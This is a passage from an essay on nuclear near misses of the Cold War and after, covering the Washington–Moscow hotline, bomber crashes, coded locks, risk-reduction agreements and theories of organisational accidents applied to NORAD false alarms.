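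The historian John Lewis Gaddis, in *The Long Peace* (1986), described tacit rules that the superpowers followed. They avoided fighting each other directly, mostly stayed out of each other's spheres of influence, and treated nuclear weapons as a last resort. On this view, each side learns more about what the other will tolerate from a crisis that ends peacefully. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), went further and argued that American leaders came to think of nuclear use as wrong as well as unwise. Her evidence includes Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States fought enemies that had no nuclear weapons of their own.

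The dates on Bennett's list give this argument some support. All twelve of his well-documented cases of leaders contemplating nuclear use fall between 1948 and 1973. He adds two borderline cases, the American wars with Iraq in 1991 and 2003, but found no evidence that either president seriously considered a nuclear strike. Secrecy must account for part of the gap after 1973, since governments have released fewer documents from later decades, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

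The close calls probably reinforced a reluctance to use nuclear weapons that people had first learned from Hiroshima. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was already complaining about a taboo on the weapons in 1953, before almost all the listed close calls. Gaddis, quoted by Nye, says American caution "may owe more to the moral and public relations-sensibilities of Washington officials" than to fear of escalation.

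The norm may also be weaker than its name suggests. In survey experiments published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that Americans' support for a nuclear strike rose steeply when they were told it would work better than a conventional one. Tannenwald herself wrote in 2018 that the taboo was weakening, and Russia has since made repeated nuclear threats over Ukraine.

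Even a strong norm of non-use would leave false alarms as dangerous as before. An officer who believes that enemy missiles are in the air will think the other side has already broken the norm, and so won't see retaliation as a violation.

### The hotline

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the textbook example of a lesson from a near miss, and it is mostly true that the Cuban missile crisis led to it. In October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive, and Kennedy's advisers once had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which one he meant. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020), the United States proposed a direct link on 12 December, in a paper on the risk of war through "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication", and the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963. The two governments signed the agreement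 on 20 June, and the link went into operation on 30 August.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a pair of teleprinters linked by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Miller calls it the first Cold War agreement aimed at nuclear dangers. Earlier arms control talks had produced almost nothing.

But the idea was older than the crisis. The official history accompanying the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) records that Washington proposed rapid communications between heads of government in April 1962, and that Moscow proposed improving them in July. Both governments therefore wanted roughly the same thing three months before the crisis, but Moscow would not separate it from a plan for complete disarmament. Private citizens had also campaigned for a hotline. According to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*, they included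 Schelling and a magazine editor named Jess Gorkin, who lobbied Kennedy, Nixon and Khrushchev in person, but officials in both countries raised objections. The two governments might well have built a hotline eventually, but the crisis made them stop bargaining over it.

Washington and Moscow used the hotline to apply pressure as well as to avoid misunderstandings. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the United States used it to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean, as its designers had intended. But one of the twenty messages exchanged was a warning from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". President Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller thinks the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. In 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger sent a message over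 it "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

Better communication between leaders would also have done little about several of the incidents of October 1962. Washington warned Moscow about the practice depth charges, but the warning never reached the submarines. At a base in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang because of a wiring fault. A hotline might have helped when a U-2 strayed over Siberia. If Kennedy had heard about it in time, he could have told Khrushchev that the pilot was lost.

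The engineers also did not build the link to work during a nuclear war. Miller cites a Harvard group that warned in 1983 that it might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", when leaders trying to stop the fighting would need it most.

### Palomares and Thule

In the early 1960s the US Air Force began keeping some of its B-52 bombers in the air at all times with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 17 January 1966 one of these bombers collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling over Palomares, in southern Spain. Seven airmen died. Four hydrogen bombs fell, and the conventional explosives in two of them went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium over farmland. Another bomb sank in the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took nearly three months to recover it.

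Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a cabin fire forced the crew of another B-52 to bail out near Thule air base in Greenland. One man died. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice, and the explosives in its four bombs detonated, scattering plutonium across the wreckage.

The second bomber was there to watch the early-warning radar at Thule, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. Sagan has pointed out that this Air Force safeguard against false alarms could itself have caused one. If the bomber had crashed into the base, or one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, just as they would have in an attack.

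After the Thule crash, the Air Force ended its routine flights with nuclear weapons. This is as clear a case of cause and effect as any in the record. The change removed a real fault, since bombs were no longer routinely aboard aircraft that could catch fire and crash.

The crash at Thule ended the flights, but they would probably have ended within a few years anyway. In 1966 McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, had proposed cancelling them. The radars were working, missiles could do much of the bombers' job, and the Pentagon would save about $123 million a year. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs objected, and the two sides compromised on a smaller number of bombers.

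The bomber that broke up over Goldsboro in 1961 was on the same kind of mission. By any technical measure it came closer to a nuclear explosion than either later crash, yet the Air Force continued the flights for seven more years. In 1961 the United States had few long-range missiles and thought it needed the bombers. By 1968 it needed them much less, and plutonium from the later crashes had landed on the territory of two allies. The closeness of the miss seems to have mattered less than what the United States would lose by ending the flights.

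The change was also narrower than it sounds, because crews kept loaded bombers waiting on runways until 1991. In September 1980, one of these bombers burned for about three hours at Grand Forks, North Dakota, while the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. American laboratories developed explosives that are much less likely to go off in a crash or fire, but the warheads on American submarines still contain the older kind.

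### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code that a higher authority holds. It addresses one of the faults that the close calls exposed, which was that a few frightened people could fire a weapon on their own. Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, so they were not a lesson learned from it.

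He was worried about who controlled American weapons in Europe. The United States had stationed thousands of them there, many for use by its allies' forces. In late 1960 members of a congressional committee toured the bases and found allied aircraft standing ready with American nuclear bombs, in some cases with a single American sentry. The sentry carried a rifle but wasn't sure what to do if the pilot started the engine. Researchers at the RAND Corporation had been studying unauthorised and accidental use since the late 1950s, and engineers at the weapons laboratories already had a workable device for preventing unauthorised use.

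The locks therefore count against the idea that governments act only after a near miss. Inspectors imagined what could go wrong with the arrangement before anything had, and persuaded the president to act. Alliance politics also helped, because Kennedy wanted to leave the weapons in Europe without handing real control of them to West Germany or Turkey, and the locks allowed him to do so.

Elsewhere the locks spread slowly. Kennedy's order did not cover the nuclear missiles that American fighters carried over Alaska that October. Strategic Air Command resisted the locks, and its bombers did not get them until the 1970s. The US Navy argued that a submarine out of contact with home must still be able to fire, and it held out until the 1990s, when an outside fail-safe review recommended a change. Britain's Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like one for a bicycle lock until 1998.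 After Cuba, a government that took unauthorised use seriously had good reason to fit the locks everywhere, but each service weighed them against its fear of being unable to fire when ordered to.

A lock stops only people who don't have the code. If a president believes a false warning and orders a launch, the crews will receive the code with the order.

### Accidents and ships

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a revised hotline agreement, which added satellite links, and an agreement on nuclear accidents. In the accidents agreement, they promised to keep improving their own safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use, without specifying how. They also promised to notify each other at once of an accident that might cause a nuclear explosion, or if their warning systems detected unidentified objects. The accidents agreement came out of the talks on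 limiting strategic arms and was not a response to any single incident. Palomares and Thule were still fresh in memory, but the negotiators also wanted something they could agree on while the harder talks dragged on.

The notification rule addresses the right problem, but it is hardest to apply when it matters most, during a warning of attack. Officers would have only a few minutes to contact the suspected attacker and decide whether to believe the answer. In the autumn of 1983, for example, Petrov's superiors might not have believed the American answer.

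The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 is less famous and probably did more good. Through the 1960s, American and Soviet crews harassed each other by steering at each other's ships, aiming guns at them and flying low overhead. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The United States proposed talks the following year. The agreement bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships, sets rules for manoeuvring close together, and has officers from the two navies meet every year to review complaints.

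Here the near misses plainly caused the change, which altered behaviour rather than just opening a channel of communication. Because the incidents were frequent and usually survivable, naval officers could compare one year with the next and see whether the rules were working, which nobody can do with nuclear crises. The rules did not end all misbehaviour. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The rules also barely cover submerged submarines, so they would not have done much for the crew of B-59.

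### Reagan after 1983

The war scare of 1983 may have been the most valuable near miss of the Cold War, if it changed Ronald Reagan's mind. In March 1983 he had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". On 18 November, a week after Able Archer ended, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to tell them no one in Washington intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about what ordinary Soviet and American couples had in common. In his memoirs he described his surprise that many people at the top of the Soviet system were genuinely afraid of America. This is complex learning in Nye's sense, because Reagan had changed his view of what the other side wanted.

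The scare's effect on Reagan is hard to isolate because so much else happened that autumn. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and found it depressing. He also received a briefing on the American war plan. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had been pressing for talks since the beginning of the year, and an election was coming. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that Reagan had already expressed the thought behind his best-known line, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", in an address in 1982. He more plausibly learned from the scare that Soviet leaders might start a war out of fear. He still needed a partner, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not take power until 1985. They put the line into a joint statement in Geneva that November.

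In September 1987 the superpowers agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, offices in each capital staffed day and night to exchange notifications. In May 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had been promoting such centres since the early 1980s, and better relations under Gorbachev explain the timing of the 1987 agreement at least as well as Able Archer does. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, the United States used its centre on 11 September 2001 to reassure the Kremlin that its heightened defences were not aimed at Russia.

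A launch notice works only if it reaches the radar operators, and Norway's did not in 1995. In 1998 the United States and Russia announced plans for a centre where their officers would sit together and share early-warning data as it came in. Presidents Clinton and Putin signed the agreement in 2000, but the centre never opened. It would have gone much further than launch notices towards fixing the problem, because each side could have checked an alarm against the other's sensors.

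### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan adopted many of the superpowers' measures in far less time. In the winter of 1986–87, India held an enormous military exercise, Brasstacks, near the border, and Pakistan feared an invasion. In December 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. In 1991 they agreed to notify each other of large exercises like Brasstacks. They later added a nuclear hotline (2004), notice of ballistic missile tests (2005) and an agreement on nuclear accidents (2007).

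They could borrow these measures because Washington and Moscow had tried them first. Bennett suggests that studies of the original hotline could help with the newer hotlines in Asia. This borrowing is the best evidence that governments can learn from other governments' close calls.

Signing agreements did not always change what governments did. In February 1999 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan met in Lahore, and their governments promised to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. By May their armies were fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir. The rules on missile tests and nuclear accidents did not cover India's accidental launch in 2022, because the weapon was an unarmed cruise missile and nobody had meant to fire it. But India could have warned Pakistan at once over existing phone lines.

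### What a close call adds

Most of these remedies had been proposed before the incidents usually credited with prompting them. Both superpowers had proposed better communications before the Cuban missile crisis, and Reagan had said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" before Able Archer. McNamara had proposed cutting the flights over Greenland to save money before the Thule crash. In these cases, the close call mainly helped break a deadlock over how to deal with a fault that was already known.

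That is still a contribution, and premise 2 of the argument from survival partly holds. But learning then depends on someone having already worked out what to change, and on the change requiring little enough sacrifice for governments to accept it. Governments could install a hotline without giving up any missiles. They kept the ability to launch on warning, although the false alarms showed its danger more directly than any other.

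Governments also could not learn from dangers they did not know about. Bennett notes that later research on the Cuban crisis and Able Archer has shown that the risks were much higher than top leaders understood at the time. American officials wrote the hotline proposal in December 1962 without knowing that the submarines they had chased carried nuclear torpedoes. When the story of B-59, one of those submarines, came out decades later, most of the people who could have used it had retired or died.

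### What still stood in late 2026

Most of the treaties that limited the weapons are no longer in force. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. The last one, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and expired on 5 February 2026. TASS's *FACTBOX* recounts that it had been failing for years and that Russia closed its bases to American inspectors in August 2022. TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) adds that Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but kept observing the limits, and offered in September 2025 to keep to them for another year if Washington did the same. Donald Trump praised the idea, but Washington gave no official answer.

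Just after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China, and that Washington and Moscow were not talking.

The measures that deal with accidents and misunderstandings have lasted better. The European Council on Foreign Relations says the United States and Russia still carry out a range of the risk-reduction measures they negotiated during the Cold War. Their risk reduction centres still operate, and their agreement to notify each other of missile launches remains in force. The hotline has moved from teleprinters to fax and, since 2008, to email. The United States has not resumed airborne alert.

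The end of New START therefore does not prove that governments have forgotten the close calls. The treaty limited how many weapons each side could deploy, but the number of weapons did not cause the incidents at Thule or on B-59. Its inspections did help each side understand the other's forces, and losing them may make a misreading more likely. But the measures most closely tied to near misses have survived, perhaps because they require so little of governments.

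The bigger gap in these agreements involves China. The European Council on Foreign Relations finds that China has far fewer of them with Russia than the United States does, and barely any with the United States. China has had a nuclear hotline with Washington since 1998 and voluntarily gave notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, but it has refused to make a binding promise to give such notice.

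On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable and did not mention arms control talks. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, mocked the pledge as a recycled vow. He has a point, but it would be new for China to discuss nuclear risks with both the United States and Russia. The declaration will have achieved more than it seemed to at first if the dialogue leads all three to agree to notify each other of launches.

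Some of the changes governments made work even if nobody remembers the reason for them. The duty officer in a risk reduction centre can send a launch notice without knowing about Able Archer. Restraint in a crisis, however, depends on what a few people believe and fear. Michael Cohen, in *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017), argued that leaders become more cautious once they have personally felt close to nuclear war, as Khrushchev did in 1962. If he is right, much of that caution is lost when the leader leaves office, and the successor has to learn about the danger from briefings. Arkhipov died in 1998, Petrov in 2017 and Gorbachev in 2022. Of the three men who signed the declaration in Shenzhen, the oldest was sixteen during the Cuban missile crisis.

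## Why did nuclear organisations fail to learn some lessons?

Leaders retire, but organisations keep files, manuals and training courses, so in principle they can retain lessons that a new president never learned. The American military did remember some of its close calls. Yet test data got mixed up with real missile warnings in 1962, 1979 and twice in March 1980. Accident researchers have two theories that differ on whether anyone should have expected a better record.

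### Two theories of dangerous technology

Normal accident theory is the view that complex, tightly linked systems will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow was worried about systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and can't immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly changes others, so there is little time to step in. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, because a mistake in the timetable doesn't quickly disrupt its other parts.

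Perrow concluded that nobody should build a system with both properties if an accident in it would be intolerable. He thought extra safety devices would help little, because each one makes the system more complicated and may tempt people to take more risks. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

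High reliability theory is the view that well-designed and well-run organisations can operate hazardous systems with almost no serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others based it on studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations. They found that people in these operations put safety first, trained constantly and paid attention to small errors. They also thought that duplicate equipment and overlapping duties made the operations safer.

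Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* reproduces a comparison by the political scientist Scott Sagan of two theories that make opposite predictions about learning from near misses. High reliability theorists think that organisations can learn by trial and error, with help from simulations. Normal accident theorists expect people to deny responsibility, report badly and rewrite history.

### What Sagan found

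In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified records to test the two theories on American nuclear forces. These forces should have suited the optimists' theory, since they had money, strict discipline and no accidental nuclear explosion in their history. According to a Roanoke Times report from the time, he found "bizarre and dangerous interactions" and more close calls than some senior officers knew about. He did not think that any of them had brought the country to the brink of nuclear disaster, but he concluded that normal accident theory described the forces much better than the optimists' theory did.

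Sagan gave three reasons in a conference summary, *Limits of safety* (1995). One is that safety devices meant to back each other up often share a hidden weakness. For example, a bomber circled over Thule to check on the radar there, but a single crash could have cut off reports from both. Another is that complexity allows two sensible plans to combine badly. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes his account of an Atlas missile in California that was ready for a test launch when the Cuban crisis began. The Air Force launched it on schedule, even though crews at the same base had since put nuclear warheads on other missiles. Soviet observers could have misread the launch.

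His second reason is tight coupling, which means that when one system fails, others soon follow. His third is that people in an organisation have parochial interests, such as their budget, their careers and their unit's reputation, which limit what they learn from accidents. Borrie reports that in the 1970s the US Air Force resisted extra safety devices for its warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons. The same interests can affect an investigation. Finding that a technician made a mistake or a cheap part broke puts nobody's budget in danger, so it is much less awkward than finding that the command system was badly designed.

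### The test tape and the exercise data

The false report of a missile heading for Florida, on the last day of the Cuban crisis, came from a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey. The operators rechecked the data and confirmed the report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* explains that someone had just loaded a tape simulating a launch from Cuba, to test the radar's software and displays, when a real satellite rose over the horizon and appeared on the radar.

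Whatever the operators changed at Moorestown, the military was still testing live warning equipment with simulated attacks seventeen years later. By then NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, had linked its sensors to a network of computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. On 9 November 1979 those computers displayed a massive simulated Soviet attack as if it were real, and it also appeared on screens at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, although he was not on board.

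Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow appeared on the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), admitted after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it.

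NORAD officers had foreseen this danger and asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the false alarm, NORAD got the money for a separate test centre, which cost $16 million. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), notes that approvals which would normally have taken 12 to 18 months took less than two. As with the hotline, a close call ended the delay in fixing a fault that people already knew about.

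While the centre was being built, NORAD relied on new rules. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on a memo from Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, telling President Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated". NORAD would no longer connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned.

Four months later, test data was taken for real data twice in two days, according to two Pentagon memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, the computer at a new west coast radar that was not yet in service treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, a switch in the wrong position at a station in Australia caused test data to be sent out as real. One memo attributes the switch error to the operator in Australia, while the other, written the same day, attributes it to a wrong order from someone at a base in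 the United States.

Brown's rules made the error much less dangerous but did not eliminate it. Before the test on 6 March, organisers gave every command centre 72 hours' notice, opened a telephone line between the centres and switched on warning lights. Everyone involved realised at once what had gone wrong, and no forces moved on either day. The military had learned to expect the mistake but not yet how to prevent it. A week later, Hartinger was still writing that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

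### The faulty chip

The alarms that followed came from a safety check. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command centres to test the lines. The messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May a 46-cent circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The first false display, on 28 May, lasted six seconds at Strategic Air Command. Early on 3 June, the screen there showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then 200. Officers rang NORAD, where nobody could see any missiles. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft anyway and started the engines. Later, the Pentagon's screen showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

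By then everyone thought the data were wrong, but the alert kept growing. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference, an emergency call among senior officers. The next level of call would have brought in the president. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officer wanted to end the incident by making sure everybody knew there was no threat. But the conference also triggered preparations for war. In Hawaii the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours. This is the kind of tight coupling Sagan had in mind, although it launched a command aircraft and not a weapon.

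Engineers added a program to catch the error. On 6 June NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by running its computers as they had been on 3 June. The new program did not catch the error in time, and the bomber crews started their engines again. In the memo published as the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious". He added that faulty equipment had caused these incidents, whereas a badly run test had caused the one in November.

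He was right at the level of parts and procedures, because a rule about test computers could not have stopped a bad chip. But the tape at Moorestown, the simulation in 1979 and the messages full of zeros all put imitation or empty warnings into equipment that also carried real ones. An organisation that had learned this broader lesson after 1962 would have looked for every place where this happened, and might then have found the line check before the chip failed.

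The repairs in 1980 did go further. NORAD changed the format of its line checks so that they no longer contained a space for the number of missiles. It also installed a screen that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other centres. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting the crews.

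The new format for the line checks is awkward for normal accident theory because it made the system both simpler and safer. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues make this objection to Perrow in general terms in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They agree with him that backup devices can cause accidents, but argue that engineers can also remove a hazard or separate the parts of a system. Ending the airborne alert after Thule was a repair of this kind.

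### Who was to blame?

Officials told the press that the chip had caused the alarms of June 1980. Sagan objected that blaming a cheap part, or a person with the wrong tape, distracted attention from how the military had designed and managed the system. In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could no longer make the suspect circuit fail, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

The management of NORAD's warning system had many faults. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes eight contractors working under four Air Force contract offices. A review group had recommended a single manager in 1977, but the Air Force had not appointed one. The Joint Chiefs also made NORAD use a standard model of computer that was not designed for the speed missile warning required. In testimony in 1981, GAO said the Air Force had accepted the deficient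 system in September 1979, two months before the first of the big false alarms.

Even the outside investigators disagreed about the lesson. Hart and Goldwater, who sat on the Senate committee that oversees the armed forces, thought the rules for buying government computers were holding NORAD back and wanted an exemption. The auditors found no evidence that the rules had caused either the delays or the false alarms. Their evidence was good, since the purchase had taken the usual 34 months and the delays came later. But Representative Jack Brooks had requested their report, and the law behind the rules was known as the Brooks Act. Each report's conclusion suited the people it was for, as Sagan's argument about parochial interests would predict.

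### A fix that worked

The Air Force learned quickly from the false alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin. A bear in Minnesota had triggered an alert, and a wiring fault at Volk Field sent nuclear-armed fighters towards the runway. The Air Force's Air Defense Command then changed the alert klaxons to prevent the same mistake.

This lesson was much easier to learn than the one at Moorestown. The fault was in one alarm circuit, and anyone who traced the wires could see why a sabotage alarm had set off the signal for war. Repairing it cost little, embarrassed no senior officer and would not delay the fighters' takeoff in a real attack. The separate test computer, by contrast, cost millions and had to compete with other projects.

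The Air Force's repair was also narrow, because it fixed a wiring fault but left other ways for an alarm to go off by mistake. During the Middle East war of October 1973, when American forces were again on heightened alert, mechanics working on the alarm at a base in Michigan set it off by accident and nearly sent B-52 bombers into the air.

### Luck and overconfidence

People may not look for a lesson if they think a crisis ended well because they controlled it. Pelopidas uses "luck" for the part of a good outcome that control does not explain, as when no weapon goes off even though the people and procedures meant to prevent it have failed or made no difference. The switch in the Goldsboro bomb was a form of control, and it worked. It was luck that the American and Soviet fighters over Siberia in October 1962 did not meet, because nobody had arranged to keep them apart.

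In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger, and he traces it to failures to learn from past crises. One problem is the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into being careful. He tested this assumption by studying unpublished French records of the Cuban missile crisis and how the French interpretation of the crisis changed afterwards. He found that some sources of overconfidence were particularly acute in France.

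French history suggests that a government can acquire nuclear weapons without having had the fright that is supposed to teach restraint. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, France had tested nuclear weapons but had no nuclear force in service, and its first bombers were not ready until 1964. Its officials therefore watched the crisis without weapons of their own to lose control of. Pelopidas also worries that, now the last senior witness of the crisis has died, later generations know it only from accounts that may make it look more manageable than it was. His French evidence is about what people believed, though, and can't show that French weapons were any less safe than American ones.

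Some officials in Washington were overconfident too. After the alarm of November 1979, Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. But Brown told Carter that the episode was reassuring on the whole, because people had caught the mistake. Weather forecasters can learn within days that they were overconfident, but Chatham House points out that nuclear decision-makers have few chances to find out.

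### Secrecy

Organisations cannot learn from close calls they do not know about. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data produced by its own computers, though its officers thought this happened two or three times a year. Records of these accident precursors would have let NORAD tell whether the system was getting better or worse.

Leaders often knew little about earlier false alarms. Several from October 1962 stayed almost unknown for many years, so the officials who ran NORAD's tests in 1979 may never have heard of the one at Moorestown. The alarm of 28 May 1980 became public only in 2012. On 3 October 1979 a radar indicated a missile from a submarine off Oregon, and the Pentagon rang Odom, then a White House aide, at four in the morning. He found the call "chilling" and wondered how to spend the four or five minutes he thought he had left. The National Security Archive's *Colonel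 Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) published new documents on the episode more than forty years later.

Historians have trouble establishing the facts of even the most famous story. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with news of some 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when a third gave the all-clear. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that day's alarm began shortly before nine in the morning. Gates may have been describing another false alarm, or the story may have become more dramatic as it was retold.

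Rival governments learned least of all. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, apparently found out about the alarm of November 1979 from American newspapers. He wrote privately to Carter that there should be "no errors in such matters". The administration replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", and the two sides then argued about tone. Discussing how warning systems fail might have helped Petrov's superiors four years later. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's alarm secret. American officials wrote a thorough review of the autumn 1983 war scare in 1990, but The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) recounts that it took researchers twelve years to get it released.

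Some of this secrecy had a reason. Brown thought that news of false alarms would weaken the Soviet Union's belief in American deterrence, and told Carter that the Pentagon should be "brutally honest internally" but make its repairs with "a minimum of publicity". An enemy could also exploit a detailed account of how to confuse a warning system. But Brown's policy relied on the Pentagon to be honest with itself, and years of refused funds and unheeded reviews suggest it needed outside pressure. Borrie notes that other nuclear states, including Britain, have been more secretive than the United States, so they have probably had less of it.

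### Did the layers hold?

A defender of the system can accept nearly all of this history and still find it reassuring. American warning relies on two different physical signals. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars detect the missile itself. In November 1979 officers noticed within a minute that neither satellites nor radars had detected the attack shown on their screens, and they ruled it false in under six minutes. In June 1980 different centres saw different numbers of missiles, in no sensible pattern. Brown concluded that the system "corrects errors before they cascade". Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way come close to unleashing nuclear war.

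This reply is strong, and it fits the evidence better than the idea that a 46-cent chip nearly ended the world. The bombers never moved, and launching an attack would have required many more decisions by senior people. The officers also had a lot of practice. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor signals and another 78 about possible threats to North America.

The auditors were less reassured, and thought the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Six minutes is also a large part of the time available if Brzezinski was right that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Sagan worried mainly about coincidence. The officers could dismiss the computers' false missiles because the sensors showed nothing, but if the Soviets had tested a missile at the same moment, the sensors would have detected it. On 15 March 1980, nine days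 after the switch error in Australia, Soviet submarines launched four missiles in training, and one briefly seemed to be heading for the United States.

### How could we tell which theory is right?

Leveson and colleagues point out that Sagan's near misses can be read as evidence of luck or of robust defences. This ambiguity comes partly from how the theories are built. Roberts proposed identifying a high-reliability organisation by how many times it could have failed catastrophically but did not. By that standard, every near miss counts as evidence of reliability. Perrow predicted that an accident would happen eventually, but not when, so no number of years without an accident can refute his theory. He also admitted that he might have partly inferred a system's complexity from how often it failed, which would make his argument circular.

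Both theories do poorly when they make firmer predictions. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident and airliners seldom crash. Mining, which he thought much less complex, has historically been very dangerous. The high-reliability researchers may have studied easier cases. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can postpone a landing. Dulac and colleagues add that the people in these organisations knew almost everything about their equipment. By contrast, NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, and its own engineers could not explain what it had done in November 1979.

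A fairer test would measure how far each error got, not only whether it ended in disaster. High reliability theory predicts that known faults will disappear after repairs and that people will catch new ones earlier. Normal accident theory predicts that new kinds of error will keep appearing, often from the safety equipment itself, and that some will get past several barriers at once.

American warning errors continued after 1979, as Perrow would expect, but staff apparently got better at catching them, as his critics would expect. Aircraft took off in November 1979, but no forces moved in March 1980. The line check then produced a new kind of false alarm. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command systems, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985) told Congress on behalf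 of the auditors that NORAD had dealt with the faults behind the earlier alarms but that "false events have not stopped".

All of that happened outside an acute crisis, but the theories differ most about what happens during one. The most useful evidence would be how often crews catch a false warning when they already expect an attack, and whether the sensors and the people checking them tend to fail together. October 1962 offers only a handful of cases. Sagan therefore argued that those who think nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever should have to prove it, without appealing to "a perfect safety record that never really existed". Commanders could get better evidence by feeding false warnings to crews who did not know they were being tested, but that would again put simulated attacks into a live warning system.

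## When does learning from near misses work in other fields?

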